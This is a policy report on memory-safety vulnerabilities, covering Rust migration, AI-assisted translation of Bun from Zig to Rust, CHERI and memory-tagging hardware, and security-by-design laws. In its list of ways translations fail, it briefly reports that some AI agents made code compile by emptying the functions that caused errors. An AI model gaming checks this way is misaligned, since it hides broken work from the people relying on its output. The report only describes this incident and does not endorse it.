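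Which of these to buy depends on where a project's queue is longest. A funder can find out by asking when each flaw was reported, when it was confirmed, when a patch was ready and when the fix was released. A project that confirms reports within days but has no patches needs developers. If patches are waiting for review, the project needs more hours from its existing maintainers, and extra scans would only lengthen the queue. Scans make sense for a project that closes reports about as fast as they arrive, as Mozilla does.

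## Moving critical code to memory-safe languages

Writing code in a memory-safe language prevents most memory-safety errors, which people would otherwise have to find, report and fix one at a time. Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, put these errors at around 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, which runs most operating systems, browsers and network equipment. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, gave a range of 60 to 70 percent in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarized. Both figures apply only to products written in memory-unsafe languages, since a web application in Java or Python has few memory errors to remove.

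### How Rust stops a memory error

Consider again the program with room for only 20 characters of a customer's name. In C, copying the name might look like this:

```c
char buf[20];
strcpy(buf, name);      // copies all of name, however long it is
```

A longer name overwrites the memory after `buf`. Rust, the usual replacement for C, checks the length at the same step:

```rust
let mut buf = [0u8; 20];
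buf[..name.len()].copy_from_slice(name);   // halts if name is too long
```

The long name now crashes the program, which can still take a service offline but does not give the attacker control of the machine.

Another common memory error is the use-after-free, in which a program hands memory back to the system and then keeps using it. In 2026 the security firm XBOW used AI to find one in Exim, a widely used mail server, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes. When an encrypted connection ended, Exim released the memory that belonged to it, but the code handling incoming mail could still write there. An attacker without a password could use this to run commands on the server. Reduced to three lines, the mistake looks like this in C:

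```c
char *msg = malloc(100);
free(msg);              // gives the memory back
msg[0] = 'A';           // writes to it anyway
```

The same three steps in Rust never become a working program:

```rust
let mut msg = vec![0u8; 100];
drop(msg);              // gives the memory back
msg[0] = 65;            // does not compile
```

Each piece of memory in Rust has one owner, and the compiler rejects any use after the owner has given it up. Java and Go prevent the same error with a garbage collector, a background process that frees memory once nothing refers to it. Garbage collectors can cause short pauses, which rules them out for some software, such as the code that runs a phone's modem.

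The compiler cannot check everything. An operating system has to talk to hardware and to old C code, and programmers put those operations in blocks marked `unsafe`:

```rust
let x = unsafe { *buf.as_ptr().add(25) };  // reads past the end; compiles
```

Inside an unsafe block, the programmer is responsible for avoiding memory errors. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. In 2025, Google's Android team found a buffer overflow in the unsafe code of an image-reading library and fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator leaves guard areas around large memory allocations, which made the flaw impossible to exploit.

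### Why changing only new code worked for Android

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) projected 36 for 2024, when most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and dropped below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

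The explanation is that flaws concentrate in new code. People find and fix the flaws in a piece of code over time, so if nobody adds new ones, the number left falls along a curve:

share of flaws left after t years = e^(−t/L)

Google's figure for the average time a flaw survives is 2.5 years, which implies that new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes from a broader study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Because most flaws arise in new code, a team that stops writing memory-unsafe code cuts off their main source, and its old code improves as people repair it.

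By this formula, if Android had stopped adding unsafe code in 2019, it would have had about 30 memory flaws a year by 2024. It reached 36 even though its developers were still adding C++. Google thinks its other work on hardening the old code may explain the extra progress, so the change of language probably accounts for most of the improvement.

The difference between the languages themselves is much larger. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust and has had one memory-safety flaw in that code, the one in the image library. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, while Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, but the ratio would still be around a thousand if the true number were five. The comparison somewhat favors Rust because people have spent many more years searching the C and C++ code.

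Writing safer code in Rust did not slow Google's developers down. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ ones. Google engineers wrote both sets of changes, and many of them use both languages. A company with no Rust programmers would have to hire or train some first.

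This approach calculates lifetimes only from flaws that people eventually found, so it leaves out those that everyone missed. AI makes this weakness more serious. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws, some decades old, in projects that had undergone millions of hours of automated testing, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026).

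In November 2026 Google patched a critical buffer overflow in Android's C++ code for making preview images. The flaw could let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), the file dates from 2017, though it is unclear when the flaw entered it. Old code has fewer flaws per line, but there is a great deal of it, and searching it now takes little effort. A team that uses memory-safe languages only for new code therefore needs some other protection for its old code. It can rewrite the most exposed parts or run them on hardware that catches memory errors, such as chips with memory tagging or the CHERI design.

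### Rewriting the most exposed parts

Google's work on the Pixel 10 modem is an example of choosing which code to rewrite. A phone modem runs tens of megabytes of mostly C and C++ code, much of it a trade secret, and processes whatever arrives over the mobile network. Google's researchers had found more than two dozen flaws in the Exynos modems that Pixel phones use, 18 of them severe. Jacobs reports in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that rewriting all of the code was not realistic. Google replaced only the code that reads replies from the internet's address system (DNS), using an existing open-source Rust library. The Pixel 10 was the first phone to ship with the change, which added about 371 kilobytes to the firmware.

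DNS code is a good target because it reads complicated data from untrusted sources and has a long record of exploitable bugs. In Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, Google has also replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts. For open-source libraries, Bradley and Sastry would add three criteria: many programs depend on the library, few people maintain it, and it has enough tests to show whether the new version works.

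Rewriting only part of a program doesn't stop an attacker who can get in through another part. The Pixel modem's new DNS code does not protect the modem's remaining C and C++ code that reads data from the network. Before paying for such a project, a funder should ask which other parts of the program read outside data, and how many of the program's past serious flaws were in the part to be rewritten.

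### Translating whole codebases with AI

Rewriting everything by hand has always cost too much. In a keynote, Wallach (2026) cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite one billion lines, or $1,000 per line.

Bradley and Sastry's Great Refactor, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would create a nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust, a memory-safe language, before 2030. The nonprofit would spend about $100 million over five years, or about $1 per line. The US government would pay $50 to $75 million and industry most of the rest. About 70 percent of the budget would pay for a staff of 43, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations. Another $10 million would go to maintainers and $5 million to AI services. According to daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of an IEEE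 Spectrum article, the project still had to raise the $100 million.

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the work would save $2 billion. They assume that 70 percent of flaws are memory errors, that fixing one costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of them, and that each exploited flaw leads to a $4.8 million incident. Those numbers produce $2 billion if the 100 million lines contain about 100,000 flaws:

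100,000 × 0.7 × ($3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000) ≈ $1.9 billion

One flaw per thousand lines is close to Google's historical figure for C and C++. But many of these libraries are old, and if old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws, the savings fall to between $250 million and $550 million. However, a flaw in a popular library can cause far more than one incident. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate of at least $500 million for Heartbleed, a single memory error in OpenSSL. The project could still pay for itself, but the $2 billion is only a rough guess.

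The budget also allows for little human review. Fifteen engineers checking 100 million lines in five years would each have to read more than 5,000 lines every working day, so machines would have to do nearly all of the checking.

DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) funds research on automated translation that combines AI with older methods of analyzing code. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is funding a three-year project at the University of Bristol with the same goal. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) explains that conventional translation programs can handle large amounts of code but stay too close to the original, so the result is full of unsafe blocks and hard to maintain. Language models write natural Rust for small examples but lose context across large projects, and their code may look right yet behave differently from the original. Canonical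 will test the method on two of Ubuntu's security components, without promising to use the result.

### The Bun translation

The largest well-documented AI translation so far is that of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun was originally written in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, much as C does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Bun's creator translated it to Rust in 11 days in May using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells Claude Fable 5.

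Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and the model wrote a guide from that discussion. It then listed which part of the code should own each piece of memory, information that Rust requires and Zig leaves the programmer to track. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents translated all 1,448. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and many failing tests. Sumner merged the new version once every existing test passed on all six platforms.

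Translating Bun's 535,496 lines cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line, plus the developer's time. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. At that rate per line, translating 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, six times what the Great Refactor sets aside for AI services, though prices may fall.

The new Bun has 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and 128 fewer bugs than the last Zig version. About 4 percent of its Rust code is in unsafe blocks, roughly the same share as in Android's. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which confirms that Anthropic had shipped the new version. None of this measures security directly, and Bun still includes large C and C++ components, such as the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari.

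The table compares the options. The costs are per line of code except where it says otherwise.

| Option | Example | Reported cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code only | Android | No extra cost reported; reviews got shorter | Flaws in old code |
| Selected parts | Pixel 10 modem | 371 KB of firmware; labor not published | Every other part that reads outside data |
| Everything, by hand | Industry estimate | $1,000 | Unsafe blocks, and all flaws until the work is done |
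| Everything, with AI | Bun | $0.31 for the model, plus one engineer | Unsafe blocks and new mistakes in translation |
| 100 million lines, with AI | Great Refactor | $1 (planned) | The same, plus users who keep the old version |

### How to check a translation, and how it fails

Checking a translation means showing that the new program does what the old one did, without the old flaws. The quickest way is to run the old program's tests on the new one. Bun was unusually well suited to this because its tests are written in a different language from the program and check more than a million results. For the many old C libraries with far fewer tests, developers can feed both versions huge numbers of random inputs and investigate every difference.

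For a small, critical part, developers can also prove mathematically that the new code has no memory errors. Runtime Verification, a company that does such proofs, rewrote the part of Linux that reads descriptions of USB cameras, compared the new version with the original, and set out to prove the new version safe. Developers had found a memory error in the original in 2008 and another in 2024. CISA added the second to its list of exploited flaws after attackers used it to unlock phones.

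Translations fail in several ways, and most of them are hard to see by reading the code.

- Similar-looking code can mean something different. One check in Bun also did some necessary work. In Zig it ran in every version, but the Rust equivalent disappears from the version that users get, so a feature broke.
- Agents can leave work unfinished. In Bun, a placeholder cut the number of file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. Earlier, some agents had made the code compile by emptying the functions that caused errors.
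- The old program may have no correct behavior to copy. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, and a tester cannot easily tell a translation mistake from an ambiguity in the original.
- Nobody may adopt the result. Maintainers who do not know Rust may be unable to look after it, and users may stay with the C version for years.

Rust also limited the harm from one of the mistakes in Bun's rewrite. The agents copied an error that let the program write just past the end of a list. The old version had no check to catch this on Linux and macOS, but the Rust version crashed instead of overwriting other memory.

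A funder can monitor a translation by asking for the share of lines in unsafe blocks, the number of regressions users report, and the share of users who have switched to the new version. If the unsafe share stays high or the project must keep fixing flaws in both versions, the translation has added work without removing much risk.

### What governments have asked for

The US government has advised developers to use memory-safe languages but has not generally required it. In 2022, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organizations to use them whenever possible, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026). In December 2023, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK asked software makers to publish memory-safety roadmaps. Each roadmap should set a date after which all new code will be in a memory-safe language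 and include a plan for training developers and handling outside components.

Voluntary guidance from CISA and the FBI in 2024 said that makers of existing products written in memory-unsafe languages should publish a memory-safety roadmap by January 1, 2026, giving priority to code that faces the network or handles encryption. In June 2025, the NSA and CISA published another guide recommending memory-safe languages. No binding US rule appears to have replaced this advice by the end of 2026.

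Governments could achieve more as customers. Bradley and Sastry propose that federal purchasing rules favor memory-safe products. Even without such a rule, a buyer can ask each supplier for its migration roadmap, the share of its new code in memory-safe languages, and the number of memory errors it fixed in each of the past three years. A roadmap without dates, or a share that does not rise from year to year, suggests that the supplier is doing little to carry out its plan.

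### Would attackers use other flaws instead?

Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to shift to other methods as memory errors become rare. Other kinds of flaw would certainly remain, but the objection also includes the claim that attacks would then be as frequent and severe as before, which is much harder to support.

Attackers already use many kinds of flaw. CISA's list of exploited flaws includes the Linux camera flaw, which is a memory error, and Copy Fail, which is a logic flaw. In 2023 the research organization MITRE ranked the types of flaw behind recent entries on the list. The top three types were memory errors, but the top ten also included missing login checks and flaws that let input run as commands.

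The security firm Securin compared flaws found by AI in 2026 with flaws that had published exploits. The table shows ranges because its source, *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), gives two slightly different sets of percentages. Injection means tricking a program into treating an attacker's input as a command.

| Kind of flaw | About 185 found by AI | 1,654 with a public exploit | All 40,323 CVEs |
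|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 50–58% | About 10% | 18–19% |
| Injection | About 4% | 24–31% | 20–23% |

Memory errors account for only about a tenth of the flaws with public exploits, so removing all of them would still leave attackers many others to use. But the count gives equal weight to a flaw in a little-used website plugin and one that lets an attacker take over a phone. It is also a poor guide to what AI can find, because AI's results depend on where people point the tools. AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, a vendor's post, cites data from UC Berkeley in which the most common AI-found flaw is cross-site scripting, a web bug unrelated to memory.

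Verma also argues that attackers' preference for other kinds of flaws is no reason for defenders to dismiss memory errors found by AI. About 16 percent of the AI-found flaws had a public exploit, compared with 4 percent of all CVEs. That is nearly four times the rate, though Verma claims five. However, attackers had used only four of the AI-found flaws.

Software written in a memory-safe language can still have security flaws. Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, reported that an August 2026 search with his AI tool found 63 flaws in open-source Rust software, each confirmed by a working demonstration. They included two in Chromium's image-processing code and six in OpenAI's coding agent. Many were crashes or inputs that made a program run extremely slowly, and others were ordinary logic errors. In some, a number lost digits in a conversion and then reached an unsafe block, which can bring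 back the memory errors that Rust normally prevents. He does not say how many of the 63 could give an attacker control of a machine, which matters most here.

Rust can also help with some logic flaws. For about six years, a flaw in Android's debugging tool let strangers connect to some phones without permission. The code that checked a connecting computer's certificate returned 1 for a match, 0 for no match and −1 for the wrong type of certificate, and the program treated any number other than 0 as "yes". Rust does not accept a number where it expects yes or no, so the programmer would have had to write out the comparison and might have noticed the third case. The flaw was harder to exploit than the one in Exim, because it affected only phones that had wireless debugging on and had already approved at least one computer.

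Android's totals are the best evidence on whether other flaws replace memory errors. Google's counts and percentages imply that other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, while memory errors fell by 187, so the total roughly halved. Google also says that memory errors tend to be more severe, easier to reach remotely and more likely to be used in attacks than other flaws, which suggests that the risk fell by more than half. However, these are counts of reported flaws, not attacks, and Google is judging its own program.

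The next few years could be different because AI also makes logic flaws easier to find, as Mosk's counts for the Glasswing firms suggest, and because the worst attacks on some products have never relied much on memory errors. An injection flaw in a router's login page, or a password the owner never changed, can give an attacker full control whatever language the router's software is written in.

The likely effect therefore depends on the product. In phones, browsers and other software that reads complicated data from strangers, attackers who can no longer exploit memory errors have few equally powerful alternatives, so attacks would probably become rarer and more expensive. In web applications and office network equipment, attackers could switch more easily to other kinds of flaws. A government could test this by taking the products that have moved furthest to memory-safe languages and counting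 the flaws of each kind that attackers exploited each year, before and after the change. Lists of exploited flaws already contain most of the data.

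## Protecting old code with memory-safe hardware

Much of the world's C and C++ code won't be rewritten in Rust because nobody has the money or staff to do it. Processors can instead help protect this code by checking each use of memory while the program runs. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, attaches limits to every pointer. Memory tagging, which recent iPhones use, labels blocks of memory and checks that each pointer has the matching label. CHERI gives a stronger guarantee, but far more people own a device with memory tagging.

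### How CHERI limits a pointer

A pointer tells a program where something is in memory. On an ordinary processor, it is only an address, which a program can change to any other address. CHERI replaces the pointer with a capability, which also records where the block of memory begins and ends and what the program may do there, such as read or write. On Morello, Arm's research processor, a capability has 64 bits of address, 64 bits for the limits and other details, and a hidden tag bit that marks it as valid (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, 2025).

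The tag bit prevents forgery. An ordinary program cannot set it, and the processor clears it if anything tampers with the capability. A program can narrow a capability's limits, but an attempt to widen them makes the capability invalid.

Suppose a program allocates 20 bytes for a customer's name in a block that starts at address 1600. The next block starts at 1632 and holds the address of a function the program will run later. An attacker enters a 200-character name.

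On an ordinary processor:

1. The program copies the first 20 characters into addresses 1600 to 1619.
2. It keeps going, and the 33rd character lands at address 1632, in the next block. The processor allows this because both blocks belong to the program.
3. The attacker's characters replace the function's address, and the program later jumps to a place the attacker chose.

On a CHERI processor:

1. The pointer to the name carries the limits 1600 to 1619.
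2. The 21st character would go to address 1620. The processor compares this with the limits and refuses, and the program normally stops.
3. If the attacker found another way to overwrite the function's address with plain characters, the tag bit would be cleared and the jump would fail.

As with Rust, the attacker can still crash the program but cannot take it over this way.

Bounds alone don't stop a use-after-free, since the old pointer's bounds are still valid. CHERI systems handle this with revocation. They hold freed memory in quarantine, search the program's memory for capabilities that still point to it, and cancel them before reusing the space. This works for the heap (memory that a program requests as it runs) but not for the stack.

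### How memory tagging differs

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. Each 16-byte slice of memory has a 4-bit tag, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI*. A pointer must have the same tag to use that slice. The name in the example would occupy two slices. If those slices have tag 5 and the next block has tag 9, the first 12 extra characters fall harmlessly into unused space, and the processor blocks the 33rd character overall.

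With only 16 possible tags, a pointer that strays into a distant block has a 1 in 16 chance of matching its tag. An attacker who can learn the tag doesn't have to rely on chance, and Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes research showing that Google's version on Pixel phones could leak tags through tiny differences in timing.

Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version of the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) and built its own protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, around it in 2025. Apple's protection changes how the system picks tags so that attackers cannot predict them, and it guards against timing leaks. It also checks tags before a memory access goes through. Apple rejected MTE's faster mode, which reports errors slightly late, because the delay gives an attacker a moment to act.

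| Error | CHERI | Memory tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Running past the end of a block into the next one | Certain to stop it | Certain, if neighboring blocks have different tags |
| Reaching a distant block with a bad pointer | Certain | 15 in 16 with random tags, lower if the attacker learns them |
| Using freed heap memory after the program has reused it | Certain with revocation, otherwise no protection | Likely, but an old tag can come up again |
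| Running from one field into another in the same block | Only if the compiler sets limits for each field | No protection |

The "certain" entries for CHERI assume that the software set the limits correctly. Li and colleagues found places in an operating system's core where programmers had deliberately loosened those limits, or where a mistake could produce a capability that covers far too much memory.

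### What it costs to adopt CHERI

Developers have to recompile their programs for CHERI and fix whatever breaks. In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) tried this on about 6 million lines of C and C++, including the KDE desktop and the libraries it depends on. They changed 0.026 percent of the lines, or roughly 1,600, in three staff-months. Translating the same code to Rust at the Great Refactor's planned cost of $1 per line would cost about $6 million.

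That comparison makes CHERI look somewhat better than it is. All three researchers had worked on CHERI before, and Watson leads its development at Cambridge. They ran the software in an emulator with limited testing, and left out browsers and office programs. When they finished, one desktop theme still crashed with a bounds error.

The amount of work also varied. Many libraries needed no changes, while fontconfig, which finds and loads fonts, needed changes to 0.42 percent of its lines. The compiler caught most problems, but some appeared only when the program ran, and tracing them took experience. The hardest programs to port are those that handle memory in unusual ways. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) cites a study in which some memory allocators, which give programs blocks of memory, needed changes to as much as 10 percent of their code. People without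 the designers' background struggle more. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) observed developers porting software and found that CHERI's warnings, error messages and thin documentation held them back.

How much extra memory and time a program needs depends on how many pointers it uses. A capability takes 16 bytes where an ordinary pointer takes 8. A million records that each hold one pointer and one 8-byte number would grow from 16 to 32 megabytes, while a photo would stay the same size. The tag bits add less than 1 percent to memory use.

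Larger pointers also fill the processor's cache (its small, fast working memory) sooner. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) measured a significant slowdown on Morello when the data fits in the cache, a smaller one when it doesn't, and almost none for copying large blocks. Buyers should therefore test the programs they run, because the average slowdown for other people's software could be much higher or lower than their own.

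Tagging has less overhead. Four bits for every 16 bytes take up about 3 percent of memory, and pointers stay the same size. Apple reports minimal slowdown on its phones, but it achieved this by devoting chip area to tagging and using tags only for small blocks, while software protects the large ones.

### How many flaws it would have stopped

Microsoft's security team checked whether CHERI would have blocked each memory-safety flaw reported to it in 2019. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) concluded that CHERI combined with other protections would have stopped at least two thirds of them. According to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), bounds checks and existing protections would have stopped about 43 percent, and adding revocation for heap memory would raise this to almost 70 percent.

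These figures are shares of memory errors. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* cites Microsoft's finding that such errors made up 70 percent of the company's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, so CHERI would have stopped a little under half of all Microsoft's flaws if 2019 was typical. The team assessed the flaws on paper and did not test attacks on real CHERI hardware. They did write working exploits against CHERI software in an emulator, using kinds of flaw that the design does not prevent.

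Li and colleagues similarly reviewed 439 flaws of all kinds in Linux and FreeBSD, with at least two people classifying each one.

| Flaws reviewed | Stopped by bounds checks | Stopped with revocation too | Stopped by Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, memory errors reported in 2019 | About 43% | Almost 70% | Not estimated |
| Linux and FreeBSD kernels, 439 flaws of all kinds | 35% | 61% | Not estimated |
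| Linux device drivers only | 38% | 70% | 84% |

For operating system kernels, 35 percent is the realistic figure at present. The CHERI version of FreeBSD has no revocation in its kernel, and Li and colleagues are not sure that a practical method of kernel revocation exists, because kernels allocate and free memory so often. Linux, for example, allocates memory for every network packet. However, the blocked flaws include the most severe ones, which let an attacker read or write memory at will and so take over the machine. Porting the kernel took seven months, and a typical device driver needed changes to only a few lines.

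Rust stopped more driver flaws than CHERI, but using it would have required rewriting the drivers. The two can also be used together. A mistake in a Rust program's unsafe block can expose all of the program's memory, but a CHERI processor would usually limit the damage to the memory that one pointer is allowed to access.

### An AI-assisted attack on tagged memory

Apple tested its memory-tagging protection against six exploit chains that attackers had used against its devices. Its researchers could not make any of them work, even after swapping in different flaws. This is good evidence that tagging breaks existing spyware, though Apple was judging its own product.

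In May 2026, Calif, a small security company, reported the first public attack on the core of macOS that worked with Apple's memory protection switched on. The attack gave an ordinary user account full control of a Mac with an M5 chip. The team found the two flaws it relied on by April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1. Claude Mythos Preview assisted throughout, including in finding the flaws.

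Calif says that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past the new protection took human expertise. Even after years of hardware work, a few experts with a strong model could exploit a remaining gap within a week. Their attack required an account on the machine, so it doesn't show that strangers can break into Macs or iPhones over the internet. Tagging still makes attacks harder, but buyers shouldn't assume that they will stay as hard as Apple found them to be in 2025.

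Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of AI against CHERI. A model would have to look for badly set bounds, missing revocation or flaws unrelated to memory, because tag matching is not CHERI's weak point. A government already paying for CHERI could give a team like Calif a few boards and a strong model to run such a test before it orders thousands of chips.

### What is on sale

Hardware with memory tagging is easy to buy. Apple turns on its version for the kernel and more than 70 system processes in every iPhone 17 model and the iPhone Air, and for at least the kernel in M5 Macs. Developers of other apps have to turn it on themselves. On Android, Google offers tagging to high-risk users who opt in.

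Nobody appears to sell an ordinary phone, laptop or server with CHERI. The commercial products are for small devices and specialized equipment. Morello was a research project that Arm built with Cambridge and SRI under the UK government's Digital Security by Design program, and its boards reached researchers in early 2022.

- SCI Semiconductor, a British company with 35 employees, has made its first ICENI chips and has orders worth more than £2 million, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). Government contracts, at £7.7 million, are worth several times as much.
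- Codasip licenses CHERI processor designs to other chip makers and plans to offer complete chips, as Cox (2026), in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*, reports.
- OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chip is in Chromebooks, plans to make CHERI an option in the next version, so that customers with certified software can leave it off.

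OpenTitan will use CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft Research designed for devices with very little memory. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that CHERIoT has built-in protection against use-after-free and supports dividing software into compartments. A compartment limits what one failed component can reach, so an attacker who takes over a sensor's network code, for example, does not automatically take over its control code too.

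Public money is now going mostly into the software and the first orders. SCI is a core supplier to the UK's Accelerated CHERI Adoption Programme. Wind River (2026), which makes the VxWorks operating system for safety-critical equipment, has a UK government contract to move it to CHERI on RISC-V, an open processor design. The company has also joined the CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes the technology. The Alliance has a plan to combine separate efforts on Linux, and Watson describes it in *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* as a living document. Until that work is done, CHERI will be hard to sell for servers.

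### How long replacement takes

Tagging took six years to get from Arm's specification to a phone with the protection on by default. After that, owners have to replace their equipment. If every buyer chose protected devices from now on and replaced them at a steady rate, the protected share would be

share protected = years since the switch ÷ years a device stays in use

After three years, 75 percent of phones that people keep for four years would be protected, compared with 15 percent of factory controllers that last 20 years. Defense equipment would also gain protection slowly. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of UK defense teams that ported their own software to Morello, reports that defense hardware and software often run for decades.

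If open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra appear during 2027, memory-safe hardware will do little against the first wave of attacks that use them, except on recent phones and computers. The reason to fund it now is to protect the equipment that people will still be using in the 2030s.

### Does it protect code nobody will rewrite?

Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include several of CHERI's designers, argue that CHERI may be the fastest path to widespread memory safety. That is plausible for code that somebody still maintains, such as an operating system, a database or the firmware of a product still on sale. Its developers have the source code and build new versions anyway, and changing a few lines per thousand takes much less work than translating the code into a memory-safe language.

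Code that nobody maintains is harder to protect. A Morello machine can run an ordinary Arm program even if the owner has no source code, but the program gets no strong protection inside its own memory until somebody recompiles it. A hospital with an old scanner whose maker has closed would need a new processor and the source code, and it probably has neither. Tagging can help more here because the system's memory allocator assigns the tags, so some programs could benefit without changes, though they would still need a chip that supports tagging.

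Even maintained programs may be only partly protected. CHERI has a hybrid mode, in which only the pointers that programmers mark become capabilities. In CheriBSD's *CheriABI desktop environment (experimental)* for Morello boards, the KDE desktop has full protection, but the Chromium browser runs in hybrid mode. The browser handles the most data from strangers, so a user could easily think the machine is safer than it is.

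Memory protection does not prevent some flaws. Li and colleagues list leaked resources, data that a program reads before setting it, and logic errors. Copy Fail would probably have worked on a CHERI machine, and so would an attack that used a router's default password. Tech.eu repeats a claim that memory safety is the key factor in about 70 percent of cyberattacks, but the familiar 70 percent figure is for vulnerabilities in C and C++ products.

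Memory-safe hardware can turn an attempted takeover into a crash, but attackers can also do damage by causing crashes. It is better for a phone's messaging app to stop than to let a spy in, but an attacker who can crash a pump controller by sending the same bad message every minute may do real harm without ever taking control of it. Buyers of industrial equipment should ask how a device restarts after a memory error and whether its other functions keep running in the meantime.

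Buyers should also ask which programs run with full protection, whether the device protects freed memory, and where developers loosened the limits by hand. With tagging, they should ask whether it is on by default, whether it checks before or after the access, and which apps it covers. Crash reports from devices in use are also worth collecting. A rise in crashes after the switch may mean that the hardware is catching old bugs, or that somebody is trying to exploit them, and developers need to find out which. If developers turn the checks off instead, the buyer loses the protection they paid for.

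## Making software makers responsible for security by design

A hospital can ask a device maker whether memory protection is on by default, but most buyers never ask and could not check the answer. Some governments have therefore tried to place security duties on makers.

The economic argument for holding makers responsible is that they decide how safe a product is, while users bear most of the loss when it fails. Suppose a company sells 100,000 home routers with the same factory password, and giving each one a unique password would cost 50 cents, or $50,000 in total. If attackers who know the shared password cost the owners $2 million, the change is worth making. But the company bears none of that loss, and shoppers can't tell a safe router from an unsafe one. Even a well-informed buyer might refuse to pay extra, because criminals often use a hijacked router to attack somebody else.

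The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) similarly cites widespread flaws in products, inconsistent updates, and users' lack of information to choose safer products. CISA compares the problem to car safety in the 1960s, when better design, such as seat belts and crumple zones, saved more lives than responding to accidents did.

### What the rules ask for

| Requirement | Attack it stops | Where it appears |
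|---|---|---|
| No shared default password | An attacker looks up the factory password and logs in | UK law, CISA's pledge; EU law requires secure default settings |
| Automatic security updates | An attacker uses a known flaw on a device whose owner never installed the fix | EU law |
| A contact for reporting flaws | A finder has nobody to tell, so the flaw stays open until an attacker finds it too | UK law, EU law, CISA's pledge |
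| A support period | An attacker uses a flaw found after the maker stopped issuing fixes | UK law (the maker must state its length), EU law (usually at least five years) |
| Removal of a whole class of flaw | An attacker finds another flaw of a kind that the maker keeps fixing one at a time | CISA's pledge |

The last requirement changes how a company writes software. For example, some programs build database commands by pasting in whatever a user types, which lets an attacker insert commands of their own, an attack called SQL injection. The maker can switch to a library that always sends the user's text separately from the command, instead of repairing each place where the flaw occurs. The memory-safety roadmaps described earlier apply the same idea to memory errors.

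The EU's five-year support period is a minimum, except for products that people will use for less than five years. Makers must base the period on how long people will probably use the product, print its end date where buyers can see it, and provide free security updates.

### Four ways to make companies do it

| Instrument | Main example | Status at the end of 2026 | What a maker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
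| Voluntary pledge | CISA's Secure by Design pledge | Hundreds of signers, but its original leaders have left | Bad publicity |
| Purchasing rule | US supplier attestations | Government-wide requirement withdrawn in January 2026 | Lost government sales |
| Product law | UK product security law, EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK law in force; EU reporting duty in force, other duties from December 2027 | Fines and removal from sale |
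| Liability | EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on sale after December 9, 2026 | Compensation to people harmed |

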